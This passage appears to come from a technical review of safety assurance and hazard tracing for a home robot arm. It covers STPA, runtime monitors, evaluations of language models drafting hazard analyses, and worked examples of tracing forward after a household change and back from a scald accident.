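In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026), each formal requirement has two labels, one for the software requirement it traces back to and one for the claim that the verification result will support. In a mail delivery robot example, these are SR1_1_3 and VR1_1_3. Software then generates the checks and puts the results into the assurance case. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a plug-in that regenerates the assurance argument whenever a specification or verification result changes. Its wider framework is meant to cover running systems too, but so far the researchers have built only the design-time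 part, which they demonstrate on a nuclear inspection robot.

Both concern checks on models before the robot runs. For the home robot, the claim "the arm stops before anyone can touch it" would also need brake and camera tests. M-7a's event log would be weak evidence for the claim because it records only the people the camera detected.

### Tracing with language models

Raeisdanaei and colleagues write the whole analysis as Python objects. A hazard object contains its losses, and a software component can require at least one STPA responsibility before it starts. A similar rule could keep M-7a from starting without a link to log entry 7. Since the analysis is code, ordinary version control records who changed what and when.

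They also had GPT-4o propose entries and links for examples from the *STPA Handbook*. Annotators judged 39 of 50 UCAs and 49 of 50 loss scenarios correct and useful. Among 75 possible links between hazards and losses, the model found every link in the handbook but also proposed others. Half of its links for a radiation therapy machine were not in the handbook, though some of these look like omissions from the handbook. For example, the handbook surely should have linked a non-patient's exposure to radiation with injury to a patient or non-patient.

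The 49 out of 50 result deserves some suspicion. The control diagram showed an aircraft's wheel brakes, yet the annotators accepted all 22 scenarios that concerned hazards from other systems, including a satellite that can't collect data. One of the printed UCAs, about a failure to engage the automatic brakes, is linked to the hazard of aircraft flying too close together, which looks plainly wrong. The researchers acknowledge that the study is very small and that the handbook may have been in the model's training data. They leave monitoring of a running system to future work.

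In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) trace hazards further into the code, but for their own tool, which uses language models to write hazard analyses. They applied STPA to the tool and derived eight governance principles from the hazards, such as logging every model call and blocking the export of a report that has failed its checks. A file links each principle to the function or data field that enforces it, and an automatic test confirms that the function or field exists. The home robot could use the same test for F-7a and M-7a. But because the test only checks existence, a function called "export gate" would pass even if it let every report through, so someone still has to test what the function does.

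The evaluation mostly covers the text the models wrote. When the tool analysed itself, a keyword search found matches for all eight governance principles with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 working together, and for three with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. With the GPT pair, a prompt containing no principles gave six matches and the full set gave three, and a longer description of the tool gave more matches than a short one. An earlier run had suggested that the full set helped most, but Tetteh and colleagues report that this didn't replicate. In a separate test with 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, 21 other principles about how to write an analysis raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. Adding the eight governance principles made no measurable difference. No outside safety engineers have scored any of the output.

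### A complete set of links and a correct one

In that self-analysis, all 156 UCAs have a hazard and a constraint. Tetteh and colleagues say this is no achievement, because the software creates the slots and the model only fills them in. The model could have marked a slot "not applicable" but never did, whereas Thomas's analysis of a train-door command leaves out one type of UCA because it doesn't apply. Some of the 156 may be there only because there was a slot to fill. Only 118 of the constraints cite a reference. The other 38 cite none because the tool tells the model not to invent sources, and a missing citation is more useful to a reviewer than a link to the wrong standard.

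A script can check that links exist. Checking that they are correct takes different work at each step:

| Link | The link exists if | Evidence that it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry 7 to SC-7 | SC-7 cites log entry 7 | A second analyst can't find a way to hurt someone while obeying SC-7 |
| SC-7 to F-7a | F-7a cites SC-7 | The analyst has judged example traces, and an independently written formula is equivalent |
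| F-7a to M-7a | The build names the version of F-7a | The C code and the formula give the same verdicts on random traces |
| `distance` to the camera | The mapping file names the camera's topic | Someone has stood at measured distances, also behind the fridge door |
| 1.75 m to the brakes | The record includes the calculation | Someone has timed the arm stopping with a full cup |
| M-7a to its events | The event carries M-7a's name | Someone has walked up to the moving arm and found the event in the log |

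The published tools are strongest in the third row. Perez and colleagues attached generated monitors to code from two of Lockheed Martin's ten challenge problems and ran it on random data. The results agreed with earlier model checking, and the tests found some violations within seconds where the model checkers had run out of time. The camera and the brakes get much less attention in this literature, probably because checking them requires physical measurements in a real kitchen.

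### Tracing forward when a toddler joins the household

Suppose the resident's daughter moves in with a two-year-old. No line of code has changed, but "only adults live in the flat" is now false. The team can work forward from there:

1. Search the recorded assumptions, as well as the hazards, for anything that is no longer true.
2. Restrict the robot until the review is over, for example by keeping the arm folded while the child is in the room.
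3. Follow every link downwards from the affected records and mark what it leads to.
4. Review each marked record, and write down the result even if nothing changes.
5. Add any new hazards.
6. Check the whole set of rules for conflicts again, install the new build and test it on the robot.

| Record | Result of the review |
|---|---|
| Stopping distance in F-7a | Rises from 1.75 m to 2.3 m, for a child running at 3 m/s |
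| Restart distance in F-7a | Rises from 1.95 m to 2.5 m |
| Predicate `distance` | Needs new tests with a crawling child and one behind a chair |
| Predicate `listed` in UCA-1 | No change, because the child isn't on the list of people who can attend to the hob |
| Log entry 10: Someone touches a zone that is off but still hot | The warning light and manual are no longer enough, so the hob needs a guard |
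| Log entry 11 (new): A child pulls a hot drink off the tray | Goes through the four questions about enforcement from the start |

The second row shows why reasons matter. If the engineer changes 1.75 to 2.3 and leaves 1.95 alone, the formula still works as a stop rule, but the arm restarts as soon as the child is 2.3 m away. This removes the gap that kept the arm from repeatedly stopping and starting. Nothing will report an error, and only the note about the 0.2 m shows that the two numbers must change together.

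Log entry 10, a hot plate that a toddler can reach, never became a formula. It may be the worst hazard in the table, but a team that traced only the running rules would miss it.

### Tracing back from an alarm or an accident

Event E-412 records that M-7a stopped the arm at 18:42 after detecting a person 1.71 m away. The resident says she was alone in the bedroom. The engineer starts at the event and works upwards, checking the build, the sensor reading, the predicate and then the formula. Saved camera data show a coat on the back of a chair. The software had misclassified it as a torso, so the predicate is at fault and needs the repair. Lowering the threshold to 1.4 m would also have ended the complaints about the coat, but the arm could then have kept moving too close to people.

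An accident without an alarm is harder to investigate because there is no event to start from. Suppose the resident reaches round the open fridge door, the arm hits her wrist and the tea scalds her, but M-7a records nothing. The team should save the trace, the build and the mapping file before anyone restarts or updates the robot. They can then work back from the loss to log entry 7 and evaluate F-7a twice, once on the recorded values and once on the true positions as far as they can reconstruct them.

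| F-7a on the recorded values | F-7a on the true positions | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Violated | Violated | The monitor wasn't running, was an old version, or had a broken handler |
| Satisfied | Violated | The camera, the predicate or the mapping file |
| Satisfied | Satisfied | The threshold, the formula, the constraint, or a hazard that nobody identified |

In the case in the second row, the recorded distance stays at 2.6 m for the last three seconds while the true distance falls to 0.5 m. The camera lost sight of her behind the fridge door, and the software kept repeating its last reading.

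F-7c should have caught that, since it checks how long ago the camera last detected the person. The team follows the other branches of log entry 7 and finds that build 3.2 has no monitor for F-7c. An engineer had removed it after a week of false alarms. The hazard log still listed the entry as mitigated because M-7a was running.

CAST is the investigation method based on Leveson's accident model, and XSTAMPP 2.0 includes a plug-in for it. The investigator identifies the hazards and constraints involved, draws the control structure as designed, examines whether each part did its job, and makes recommendations. The control structure can include people and organisations as well as software. An investigation of the scald would therefore cover the camera, the missing monitor, and how one engineer could remove a safety rule without anyone updating the entry that depended on it.
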